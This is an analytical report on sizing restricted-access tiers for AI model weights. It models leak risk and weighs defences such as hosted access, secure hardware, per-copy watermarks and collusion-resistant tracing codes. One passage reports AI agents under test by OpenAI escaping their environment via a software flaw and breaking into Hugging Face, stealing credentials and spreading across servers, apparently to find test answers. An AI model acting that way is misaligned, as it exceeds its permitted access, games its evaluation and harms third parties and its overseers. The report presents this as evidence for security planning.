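| Holders admitted | Expected leaks per year | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance if everyone were like the first 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.09 | 9% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 45% | 10% |

Ten times as many holders would cause 59 times as many leaks. If a developer watched the first 100 holders for a year or two, somehow learned that their leak rate was 1 in 10,000, and used that rate to plan a tier of 1,000 holders, it would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four.

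The increase could be smaller than this because vetting predicts poorly who will leak, as spies with security clearances show. Someone who applies in order to steal the weights will try to look like a good applicant, and may be among the first admitted. The developer also vets only the person who signs the licence, so the students and administrators at a famous laboratory may be no safer than those elsewhere. If vetting did not predict leaks at all, the average risk would stay the same however many people the developer admitted.

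Vetting is likely to get worse as the number of holders grows. A developer with twenty applicants can call a colleague of each one, but Meta can't have had much time to vet each of the thousands of researchers who reportedly received LLaMA.

### When the developer is wrong about everyone at once

Differences between holders largely cancel out, since a tier with some unusually risky people will normally have some unusually safe ones too. But if the developer misjudges how badly outsiders want the model, or how well the licence deters people, every holder's leak rate will be higher or lower than expected, and those errors won't cancel out. The nearly sevenfold rise in referrals of American press leaks between 2015 and 2017 shows how large such an error can be.

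To calculate with an uncertain rate, the developer works out the chance of a leak for each possible value of p and then averages these chances, weighting each by how plausible the value is. A convenient choice is the exponential distribution, in which the lowest rates are the most plausible and higher ones become steadily less so. If the average is 1 in 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that the true rate is below the average and a 5 per cent chance that it is more than three times as high. With an average rate of m, the chance of no leak in T holder-years, which is e^(−pT) for a known rate, becomes 1/(1 + mT). The leak probability is therefore

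mT / (1 + mT)

| Holder-years | Rate known to be 1 in 1,000 | Uncertain rate averaging 1 in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 83% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 91% |

Uncertainty about the leak rate lowers the estimated chance of a leak from a large tier. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a leak is already almost certain over 5,000 holder-years, so a much higher rate would raise the probability only slightly. A much lower rate could reduce it substantially, because 5,000 holder-years may well then pass without a leak.

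Uncertainty about the rate doesn't make a large tier safe. More holders still mean more risk, whatever the true rate is. If the weights could leak more than once, the expected number of leaks would also be unchanged, at five in 5,000 holder-years. Uncertainty noticeably lowers the chance of a leak only where that chance is already far higher than most developers would accept. For a leak tolerance of 10 per cent, it raises the limit only from 105 holder-years to 111.

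For a small tier, uncertainty can even raise the chance of a leak, depending on what the developer means by an estimate of 1 in 1,000. The exponential calculation keeps the average at 1 in 1,000. But many people who give such a figure mean a best guess, and would admit that it could be ten times too high or too low. If 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 are equally plausible, the average is 3.7 in 1,000, mostly because of the highest value. One hundred holders then have a 25 per cent chance of a leak in a year, compared with 9.5 per cent if the best guess were certain. A developer who treats a best guess as an average will therefore admit too many people.

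A shared rate does at least let the developer learn about the whole tier from part of it. With the exponential distribution above, 1,000 holder-years without a leak halve the expected rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A tier of 1,000 holders would still have a one in three chance of a leak in the following year. If later recipients are riskier than early ones, the early recipients' record is weaker evidence about the later ones.

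### How a crowd may change its members

So far we have assumed that a new holder adds risk without changing how the others behave. But there are several reasons to expect that a larger tier makes each holder more likely to leak.

A leaker among many holders is more anonymous and so has less reason to fear discovery, as the FBI's difficulty in finding Donald Sachtleben suggests. Gipiškis and colleagues write that informal sharing by approved people makes it hard to track who has access, so a developer may not have a complete list of suspects.

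People also guard a secret less carefully if they know that thousands of others have it, and they may feel that sharing it once more does no harm. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers made a similar argument in court, saying that many of the documents were available to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors. The jury rejected the argument, but a holder deciding whether to send a colleague the file may find it convincing.

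Thieves may also notice a large group of holders more easily. More people mention the model in papers and on their websites, so an intruder can find more laboratories to try, and someone trying to buy the weights can find more people to approach.

A simple formula shows how much such effects could matter. Let each holder's yearly leak rate be

p = 1 in 10,000 × (1 + n/500)

The 500 is illustrative, and means that a holder in a tier of 500 is twice as likely to leak as one who is practically alone. Going from 100 to 1,000 holders raises each holder's yearly chance of leaking from 1.2 to 3 in 10,000, and the expected number of leaks from 0.012 to 0.3 a year, a 25-fold increase. The chance of at least one leak in a year rises from 1.2 to 26 per cent, whereas it would rise from 1 to 9.5 per cent if holders did not influence one another. Keeping that chance to 5 per cent limits the tier to about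 315 holders, compared with 513 without influence.

The existing data can't confirm or refute a formula like this. Grimes had exactly one exposure for each of his three conspiracies, so his leak rate is roughly one divided by the number of person-years, and a larger group automatically gets a lower rate unless it was exposed sooner. The smallest group had by far the highest rate, but that pattern would appear even if group size had no effect, so it doesn't contradict the formula. The same flaw affects any comparison between LLaMA's thousands of recipients and Mistral's few customers.

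American clearance holders are also a poor test of whether a group's size affects how often its members leak. Their rate of known espionage fell by more than two-thirds after the 1980s with no comparable change in their number, so something other than size must explain the fall. And a leaker hides only among the people who could have opened the same document, whose number has little to do with the total number of clearances.

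There are also reasons to expect the effect to level off. The chance of being caught can't fall below zero, so most of the loss of deterrence probably happens between the first handful of holders and the first few hundred. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 holders would hardly change a leaker's chance of being caught, but the formula above nearly doubles each holder's leak rate over that range. Traceable copies would weaken the effect further, because investigators could start with one laboratory instead of the whole tier.

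Some would-be leakers may become less likely to act as more people hold the weights. Suppose several holders want the model to be public, but each would prefer somebody else to take the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If each stands to lose half as much by leaking as they would gain from a public model, then in the standard solution the chance that somebody leaks is 75 per cent with two such holders and falls towards 50 per cent as their number grows. This result depends on the holders all knowing about one another and reasoning in the same way. It should not reassure a developer much, because a larger tier is also more likely to include someone who would leak regardless.

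Holders can also influence one another more directly. In February 2026 American prosecutors indicted a former Google hardware engineer, her husband and her sister, accusing them of working together to steal trade secrets from Google and two other technology companies. A group like this adds several dangerous holders but probably only one leak, so treating its members as independent would slightly overstate the chance that the weights get out. In a research community, assuming independence seems more likely to understate that chance, because a student who sees the lead researcher send the weights to a friend learns that the licence doesn't matter.

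A developer could look for the crowd effect in minor breaches of the licence, such as sharing with an unlisted colleague, which are presumably far more common than public leaks. If breaches per holder rise as the tier grows, and the new holders are no less reliable than the old ones, that would be the first real evidence of the effect. Until such data exist, the effect is plausible enough to justify some caution about large tiers, but there is no basis for estimating its size.

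### One flaw that exposes every copy

Some leaks don't originate with any one holder. If all recipients download the weights from the same hub, an intruder who takes control of the hub can take them too, however careful the recipients are. A flaw in software that every laboratory uses would likewise put all of them at risk on the same day. If c is the yearly chance of a leak from such a common cause, the formula becomes

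leak probability = 1 − (1 − c)^t × (1 − p)^(nt)

Suppose that the yearly chance of a leak from the common cause, c, is 2 per cent and each holder's own yearly chance of leaking, p, is 1 in 10,000, both invented figures. Over one year, the chance of a leak is 11 per cent for a tier of 1,000 holders, 3.0 per cent for a tier of 100 and 2.1 per cent for a tier of ten. Cutting the tier from 100 to ten therefore removes nine-tenths of the holders but less than a third of the risk. Over three years, the common cause alone creates a 5.9 per cent risk, which would exceed a developer's tolerance of 5 per cent however small the tier.

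In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing showed the danger to hubs by breaking into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 production servers and gained complete control of at least one.

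Elastic, a software company, reports that Hugging Face later found the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to cybersecurity challenges in five datasets. By that account, the breach did not reach restricted models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against treating the customer content as the full extent of the intrusion, which also included an internal database and service credentials.

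This is only partly reassuring, because the agents had no reason to go after restricted weights. They were looking for answers to a test, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). It is unclear whether they could have reached any restricted weights. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which are passwords that let a program use an account. A token stolen from one approved researcher might be enough to download a restricted model under that researcher's name.

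In the same incident, the agents got from OpenAI's test environment to the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that stores and delivers software packages. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, has since fixed the flaw, but other organisations running the same version were presumably vulnerable until then.

Having recipients use different systems protects against losing every copy at once, which matters for backups, but it can make a leak more likely, because one exposed copy is enough to end a restriction. If ten laboratories each use their own storage company and each company has a 1 per cent chance of a breach that exposes the weights, the tier's risk is 9.6 per cent. If all ten use one company with the same 1 per cent chance, the risk is 1 per cent. Sharing is worse only if the shared system is roughly ten times as likely to be breached, either because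 it is easier to break into or because it attracts more thieves.

Common causes are also much harder to estimate than individual leak rates. One thousand holders who use one hub for two years without a leak provide 2,000 holder-years of evidence about themselves, but only two years of evidence about the hub. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the hub's leak rate is 1.5 leaks a year, which is so high that it excludes almost no plausible rate. A developer therefore has to judge c by examining how the hub stores the weights and who can reach them, rather than by relying on the tier's clean record, however large.

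## Measures that lower the leak rate

A developer can admit more laboratories at the same risk by reducing the number of people at each one who can copy the weights (n), making each of them less likely to cause a leak (p), or shortening the time they have access (t). If p is 1 in 10,000, a developer who accepts a 5 per cent chance of a leak over three years can allow 513 holder-years, or 14 laboratories with 12 holders each. Halving the holders per laboratory, the leak rate or the time with access doubles the limit to 28 laboratories, and halving all three raises it to 114. These gains apply only to risks that grow with the number of holder-years, so they do not make a breach at a shared model hub any less likely.

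### Fewer people with access to each copy

The basic security rule is least privilege, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as giving access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. The rule covers buildings and computing clusters as well as software. Google DeepMind also recommends strong identity checks, such as physical security keys, and a dedicated team that monitors who has access and how they use it. The team can withdraw unneeded access and notice odd behaviour early.

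That plan is for a company's own staff, so a developer would have to write similar rules into its licence. For example, a laboratory of 12 holders could put the weights on a separate machine, leave that machine out of the nightly backup, and give only two researchers and one administrator access to the folder. The other researchers would have to ask one of the two to run their experiments. The laboratory would lose little by not backing up the weights, because it can download them again. With three holders per laboratory instead of 12, the limit rises from 14 laboratories to 57.

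Cutting the number of holders from twelve to three helps less if the nine who lose access were unlikely to leak the weights anyway. A backup technician who never opens the folder has little reason to post the weights, although a hacker could still use the technician's account. If the three remaining holders account for half of the laboratory's risk, removing the other nine only halves it.

### Research without the files

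Hosted access removes the laboratory's staff from the count of people who hold the weights. But many researchers want to change a model as well as query it, and older services let them do so only with the provider's own training algorithm. Tinker, a newer service, is more flexible. Thinking Machines Lab announced it on 1 October 2025, according to *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* (Crouse, 2025).

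*The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had early access to the API, explains how it works. A researcher creates a LoRA adapter, the small file of adjustments used in fine-tuning, on Thinking Machines' server, then sends examples and a formula that scores the model's outputs. The server runs the model, calculates how to change the adapter to improve the score, and updates the adapter on request. The researcher can question the altered model and download the adapter, but nobody at the laboratory becomes a holder of the model's own weights.

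These few operations are enough for most common training methods. Thinking Machines says early users at Princeton trained models to prove theorems, and others at Stanford trained one for chemistry. However, Tinker has not had to protect secret weights, because it launched with models whose weights were already public. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company's own model is also on Hugging Face. Tinker is therefore good evidence that researchers can work this way, but not that its servers would prevent theft.

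Some research still requires access to the weights themselves. Redwood Research names interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as the main kind that needs detailed access to the most capable models. Work on faster software, new training algorithms and perhaps compression also needs direct access to weights, but researchers can usually use small models or early, weaker versions of large ones. A server could record a model's internal values for interpretability researchers, but the data are bulky. Storing 10,000 16-bit numbers for each of a million words takes 20 gigabytes.

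Redwood Research thinks that most research inside AI companies could be done without direct access to powerful models' weights, and that cutting the share of researchers with such access even to 10 per cent would be a big improvement. If only 10 per cent of outside laboratories needed copies too, 14 with copies and 126 with hosted access would carry about the same holder risk as the original 14. The share that could manage without copies is probably lower among outside laboratories, because those that apply for weights may be the ones that most need them.

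Hosted access has its own risks. Google DeepMind warns that, over time, users can use a model's answers to extract its approximate weights or details of its design, or to train an imitation. Redwood Research adds that users might secretly train the model to misbehave, and that nobody knows whether a developer could reliably detect this. Redwood is also unsure how hosted access affects computing efficiency, because sending every step over a network wastes time, but handling several users' requests together can save some.

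### Hardware that runs weights without revealing them

Secure hardware could let a laboratory keep a model on its own premises without being able to copy it. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts data in memory with keys that the machine's operating system never has. The hardware can also produce a signed record of the software it has loaded, which lets someone elsewhere check the machine, a process known as attestation. A developer could send encrypted weights and release the key only to a machine that passes this check.

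Confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips protects the weights in memory and on the links between processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Google already sells a version of its cloud for customers' own data centres that runs its closed Gemini models and supports confidential computing (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Paypers' *nvidia teams up with google cloud to bring ai reasoning to businesses* notes that this protects both the owner's model and the customer's data from unauthorised access.

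Hardware that loads only approved software slows a model slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives a slowdown of under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. The hardware hinders research more, because a laboratory using it can't freely inspect or alter the model. Google DeepMind expects that training inside such hardware would require bigger changes to a company's systems and make it harder for engineers to find faults.

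The survey also warns that the hardware is not secure by design against someone who can physically tamper with it, as a laboratory that keeps the machine on its own premises could. A developer should therefore count the laboratory's staff as holders with a lower leak rate, not as people without access. If the hardware made each of them a tenth as likely to cause a leak, the limit would rise from 14 laboratories to 142. The factor of ten is invented. A flaw in the chip could also expose the weights at every laboratory at once.

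### Marks that identify each copy

When researchers must have the files, the developer can try to lower p by giving each of them a traceable copy. Some of a model's many weights can be changed slightly with little effect on its answers, so the developer can write a different secret pattern into each copy and look for those patterns in a leaked file. Google's AlphaFold 3 files carry identifiers, and Mistral said its leaked "miqu" model had a watermark, but neither company has shown how well its marks survive tampering.

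Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, put a watermark in the table that converts words into numbers. They solve a set of equations to find values for which a calculation with the recipient's secret key comes out close to zero. The developer can later repeat the calculation with each recipient's key to see which one gives a result near zero. The method needs no retraining. They report that the marks survived fine-tuning and compression in tests on models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

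*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) reports the largest test of telling recipients apart. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word to a few of them. The developer gives each recipient a code of, for example, 16 symbols with four possible values each. It trains one adapter for every value at every position, 64 in all, and merges the 16 that match a recipient's code into that recipient's copy. When the developer enters a secret phrase, the router picks an expert that reveals one symbol. The developer can also read the code directly from the weights.

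Liu and colleagues tested groups of up to 10,000 recipients and identified every unaltered copy correctly in ten trials. After ordinary fine-tuning they could still read at least 98 per cent of the symbols in the marks, and the marks remained readable when they rounded the weights to 4 bits. Their models had at most about 30 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. *SEAL* (2025) reports a similarly durable mark for proving who owns a model, with about 1 per cent of its bits wrong after fine-tuning, compression and other changes.

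A leaked model may also turn up inside a commercial service, where the developer can ask it questions but can't see the weights. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train each copy to give unusual answers to secret questions. They fitted 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs into a model with 8 billion weights without noticeably harming it. After fine-tuning, 77 per cent of the pairs survived when the model had been given 1,024, and more than 60 per cent survived when it had been given 8,192.

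Marked copies are somewhat less useful for research. Liu and colleagues' copies kept on average 96.9 per cent of the original model's accuracy on four tests, and laboratories with slightly different models may find it harder to reproduce each other's results. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that avoids both problems by giving recipients different files that produce the same answers. According to the paper, however, an expert might erase the part that identifies the recipient.

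### Recipients who compare their copies

Ten bits are enough to give 1,000 recipients different marks, since ten bits have 1,024 combinations. But two recipients who compare their files can find parts of the marks where the files differ, and may be able to combine the files into a copy that points to neither of them, or even one that points to someone innocent. One person can also obtain several copies by applying under different names.

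In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that can identify at least one colluder. It relies on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change the mark only where their copies differ. For each position in the mark, the developer secretly draws a probability, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise.

When a copy leaks, the developer compares its mark with each recipient's, position by position, and adds up points. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) gives more points for matching a rare bit than a common one. Suppose a position had a 10 per cent chance of being a 1, and the leaked copy has a 1 there. A recipient who also has a 1 gains 3 points, and one who has a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's expected score is then 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. Colluders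 build the leaked mark from their own marks, so their combined score grows with the number of positions, and with enough positions at least one of them will stand out.

Here c is the number of colluders, n the number of marked copies, and ε the highest acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. Tardos's code needs

length in bits = 100 × c² × ln(n/ε)

For five colluders among 1,000 recipients and a 0.1 per cent chance of a false accusation, the code length is 100 × 25 × 13.8, or about 34,500 bits. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) rounds the logarithm up to a whole number and gets 35,000. Mathematicians have since shown that much shorter codes are enough.

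| Result | Constant in place of 100 | Bits for this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tardos's original proof | 100 | 34,500 |
| Blayer and Tassa's tighter proof | 85 | 29,400 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, for two or more colluders | 23.79 | 8,200 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, for very large coalitions | 4.93 | 1,700 |

The bottom row is only a guide for a coalition as small as five. *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014) gives the theoretical minimum for very large coalitions as about 2 × c² × ln n. All these lengths grow with the square of the number of colluders, so planning for ten instead of five takes four times as many bits. Going from 1,000 recipients to 10,000 adds only 17 per cent to Tardos's length.

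A model with 8 billion weights has more than 200,000 weights for each of Tardos's 35,000 bits, but the marks that researchers have tested on language models are usually far shorter. Liu and colleagues got their strongest resistance to collusion from a mark of 12 symbols with 16 possible values each, or 48 bits. With it they identified every member of coalitions of up to 20 among 10,000 recipients. *Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (2014) gives a formula for symbols with more than two possible values, and by that formula a code that works against any collusion strategy would need roughly 490 symbols. Liu and colleagues needed so few because their colluders all combined their files in one known way, which preserved information about how many of them had each symbol, so their result doesn't guarantee success against cleverer colluders.

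Nasery and colleagues tested four strategies colluders could use, including the one they considered most effective. They almost always caught at least one of three colluders among 2,048 recipients when each copy contained about 500 secret questions. Their proof requires about 770 times as many questions for five colluders as for three. They think large coalitions are unlikely, because running several copies to answer each query multiplies a service's costs. That argument doesn't apply to someone who combines copies once and posts the result.

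The marking assumption can also fail. In *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023), Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González applied Tardos's method to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They could trace colluders by querying the network, but warned that a merged network may produce outputs that none of the originals produced. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes that Tardos's code is not secure if colluders can blank out parts of the mark, but that a later code based on it is secure. A developer should therefore use a code that tolerates damage and make it well above the minimum length.

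### When a mark deters

A mark lowers p only if a would-be leaker knows about it, believes it works and fears being named. *BlackCATT* (2026), a paper on tracing copies of jointly trained models, argues that even imperfect marks deter leaks because colluders can't reliably judge their chance of being caught. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how many leaks marks prevent.

A mark doesn't deter someone willing to be identified, as Edward Snowden was, or a hacker, because it points to the laboratory that the hacker robbed. If a buyer keeps stolen weights private, the developer never gets a file to examine. Nor can a mark prove that the leak began with the recipient. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a tracing scheme for shared models, acknowledges that it can't show whether a copy leaked from the recipient or from the server that issued it. A developer can reduce this doubt by deleting its own copy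 of the marked weights once the recipient has them and keeping only the information needed to recreate the mark.

If 12 people can open the folder that holds a laboratory's marked copy, the mark leaves 12 suspects, so marking works better with least-privilege access or a separate copy for each person. Suppose half of p comes from people who might fear exposure, and marks deter half of them. The leak rate then falls by a quarter, and the limit rises from 14 laboratories to 19. This is a useful gain for a cheap measure, but far smaller than one might expect from the perfect identification rates in the experiments. Identifying the leaker also doesn't undo the leak, although the developer can refuse to give the leaker the next model.

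### Limits on copying speed

Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre makes theft slower and easier to notice. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend enforcing the limit in hardware on the outgoing connections, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a limit set there. At one megabyte per second, copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than nine days. Copying a model with 8 billion weights would take under four and a half hours, so the measure works best for very large models.

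A hosted service can tolerate a low limit because text takes up little space. The limit would slow interpretability researchers more, since the 20 gigabytes of internal values in the earlier example would take over five and a half hours to send. A limit also helps only if somebody is monitoring transfers. Redwood Research points out that ordinary AI research produces very large files, so a large transfer may not look suspicious.

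For gated downloads, the developer must send the whole file, and afterwards only the receiving laboratory can limit its own network connections. The laboratory could instead keep the machine holding the weights off every network, which Gipiškis and colleagues call an air gap. This blocks remote theft, but someone could still copy the weights to an external drive. There is little public evidence of how much either measure lowers p, so a developer has no good basis for raising the limit on the number of holders by a particular amount.

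### Access that expires

If each laboratory needs the weights for only six months, the developer can admit one group after another. The 513 holder-years then cover six groups of 171 holders, or 85 laboratories over three years instead of 14. This arrangement is worse for long projects and for anyone who wants to check a result after access has ended.

The developer can end hosted access by closing the account. On secure hardware, the developer could refuse to renew the decryption key, which works if the machine doesn't keep the old one. With an ordinary download, the developer has to trust the laboratory to delete every copy, including backups and fine-tuned versions. If a fifth of the holders in each group kept the file until the end of the three years, the chance of a leak would rise from 5 to 7.4 per cent.

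Rotation could also raise the chance of a leak even if everyone deletes the file, because much of the risk may come soon after a recipient gets the weights, as the early leaks of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA suggest. In the extreme case, all of the risk comes then, so shortening access from three years to six months removes none of it, and each new group adds another 5 per cent chance of a leak. Six groups would then have a 26 per cent chance between them. A developer should therefore set expiry dates for laboratories it would admit anyway, but not assume that those dates let it admit others without adding risk.

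## Deciding how many holders to admit

A developer can work out the size of a tier in six steps.

1. Decide how long the weights must stay restricted.
2. Set the leak tolerance from the harm that a leak would do.
3. Choose a range of plausible values for the per-holder leak rate, p.
4. Calculate the largest number of holders that keeps the risk within the tolerance.
5. Divide that number by the number of holders at each recipient.
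6. Keep a margin for whatever the calculation leaves out.

The developer should take the first two steps before it looks at any applications. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose whatever period and tolerance would let every good applicant in.

### Choosing the containment period

A leak does most of its harm while the public has nothing comparable. For a general-purpose model, the containment period can therefore end once people can freely download an equally capable one. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its researchers measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model.

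This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the benchmark scores. If its estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the gap is less than a year.

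The lag is also an average, measured back from an open model's release to the release of the closed model it matches. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the leading closed model scored 60 on that index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. A developer whose model is well ahead of its competitors may have much longer than four months before an open model matches it.

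Four months is the wrong period for several kinds of model. If the developer restricts a model because of one dangerous ability, it needs the lag for that ability, which can differ from the general one. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. A specialised scientific model may have no open competitor on the way. Other models are restricted because their training data is sensitive. The *BloombergGPT* (2023) paper, on a language model for finance, warns that people can extract training text from a model's weights, so anyone with the weights might also get at the company's collection of financial documents. Those documents would remain sensitive even if an equally capable open model were released.

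The four-month lag starts at the closed model's release, so a developer who hands out copies three months later may need to contain them for only one more month. The lag could grow if developers of open models begin to hold back their most dangerous models.

### Setting the tolerance

To set a tolerance for leaks, the developer has to estimate how much a leak would add to the harm people can already do with public models. It should assume that somebody will remove the leaked model's safety training. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a suitable test, which Thinking Machines ran before publishing its Inkling models. The company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons and cyberattacks than existing open models did. If Thinking Machines had shared Inkling only with a restricted tier, this result would have justified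 a high tolerance.

The value of the tier's work sets an upper limit on the tolerance. Suppose the developer thinks the research is worth 100 units and a leak would do 1,000 units of harm. At a 10 per cent chance of a leak, the expected loss equals the gain, so the tier is worth having only if the tolerance is below 10 per cent. These units are rough, but a developer who can't say whether a leak would do ten times or a thousand times as much harm as the research would do good has no basis for choosing a tolerance.

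A leak also does less harm the closer it comes to the end of the containment period. If the harm falls steadily to zero and leaks are equally likely at any time, the average leak does half as much harm as one on the first day. But a developer who runs one tier after another accumulates risk. If five successive models each have a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 41 per cent.

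Developers can overestimate the harm from a leak. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes how Meta first tried to stop the spread of the leaked LLaMA weights and then, in July 2023, released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Meta may have had commercial reasons for the change, but it probably would not have released a stronger model if the leak had been a disaster.

### A worked case

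Suppose a developer's language model matches the best closed ones, and the developer will accept a 10 per cent chance of a leak. If p is 1 in 1,000 and the weights must stay restricted for a year, the formula allows about 105 holders. Each laboratory that applies for the weights has 12 holders, so the developer can admit eight laboratories.

If the developer needs only four months, the limit rises to about 316 holders, or 26 laboratories. With the stricter lag of six months, the limit is 210 holders, or 17 laboratories.

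All these figures depend on p, and 1 in 1,000 is little more than a guess. Leaks by people with Top Secret access suggest a rate of at most about 1 in 10,000, and LLaMA's first week suggests one slightly above 1 in 100. The table shows how many 12-person laboratories the developer could admit at each rate. For the bottom row, the developer considers the three rates equally likely and keeps the average of the three leak probabilities to 10 per cent.

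| Per-holder leak rate (p) | One year | Six months | Four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 87 | 175 | 263 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 17 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Any of the three, equally likely | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The bottom row is much closer to the 1 in 100 row than to the others because the highest rate contributes most of the risk. A developer who is this unsure should therefore admit seven laboratories, not 26, for four months. If each laboratory gave only three people access to the weights, the same limit of 92 holders would cover 30 laboratories.

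The four-month column also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time. If nearly all of it comes in the first weeks, as the early leaks of Stable Diffusion and LLaMA suggest, a four-month tier is almost as risky as a one-year tier, so the one-year column is safer to use.

The figure of seven laboratories is still provisional, because averaging over p covers only uncertainty about individual holders. A model hub with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a breach would use up about a fifth of the tolerance over one year. If the laboratories turned out to have 18 holders each instead of 12, a risk of 10 per cent would become almost 15. The developer could begin with four or five laboratories, check how many people at each can open the folder, and then decide on the rest. Starting small causes some delay, but the developer can admit more laboratories later, whereas it can't reliably take copies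 back.

### Weighing each researcher against the risk

Within a limit of 105 holders, the developer still has to decide whether each researcher is worth admitting, by comparing the value of the researcher's work with the risk that he or she adds.

The simplest assumption is that every researcher is worth the same amount, v, and is the only holder at his or her laboratory. If a leak costs C and holders act independently, then

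net benefit = vn − C × (1 − e^(−pnt))

The first term grows in a straight line with the number of researchers. The second, the expected harm from a leak, rises quickly at first and then flattens, as the chance of a leak does. The first term minus the second is therefore convex, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl. The highest point of such a graph is always at one end, so it is best to admit either no researchers or all who qualify.

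For example, if a leak costs 1,000 and p × t is 0.001, the first researcher adds 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 to the expected cost. If each researcher's work is worth more than 1, the developer should admit them all. If it is worth only 0.5, then 100 researchers produce work worth 50 and an expected leak cost of 95, a net loss of 45. The net loss peaks at 153 with about 690 researchers, then shrinks, and becomes a net gain beyond about 1,600.

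At 1,600 researchers, however, the chance of a leak is 80 per cent. A developer who still wants to admit that many is close to deciding that the weights should be public, and might do better to publish them with proper documentation at a time it chooses.

A middle size can be best if some researchers are much more valuable than others and the developer admits the best first. Suppose the value of the nth researcher is 5e^(−n/50). The first is worth almost 5, the 50th about 1.8 and the 100th about 0.7. The added leak cost of the nth researcher is 1,000 × 0.001 × e^(−0.001n), or e^(−n/1000), which stays close to 1 throughout this range. The developer should keep admitting people until the two are equal:

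5e^(−n/50) = e^(−n/1000)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln 5 = n × (1/50 − 1/1000), or 1.609 = 0.019n, so n is about 85. The chance of a leak with 85 holders is 1 − e^(−0.085), or about 8 per cent. The research is worth about 204 in total and the expected loss from a leak is 81, which leaves a net benefit of 123.

A small error in the number of researchers admitted barely changes the net benefit, which is still 120 with 105 researchers. The number of holders per researcher matters far more. With three holders per researcher, each researcher adds about three times the risk, and the best size falls to 30 researchers. With 12, the risk from even the first researcher outweighs the value of their work, so the developer should admit nobody. The developer should therefore rank applicants by value per holder. A pair of researchers whose joint work is worth 6 is a better choice than a laboratory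 of 12 whose work is worth 20.

The benefit of giving a researcher the weights is limited to the work they could do with them but not through hosted access. That benefit is close to zero for someone who only wants to query the model.

The best size also depends on p. If p is ten times lower, the best size rises from 85 to 197, and if p is ten times higher, it falls to zero. A developer who considers all three values of p equally likely should admit about 27 researchers, which gives an average leak risk of 9 per cent.

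### Are restricted tiers worth having?

Disagreements about restricted access are mostly about the quantities in this calculation. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, expected leaks of weights to be frequent. If they are right, a developer should hand out copies only of models that it could accept becoming public. They don't go quite that far themselves, and still support gated download for some auditors, researchers and collaborators, as long as the developer vets them, records who they are and, where feasible, marks each copy.

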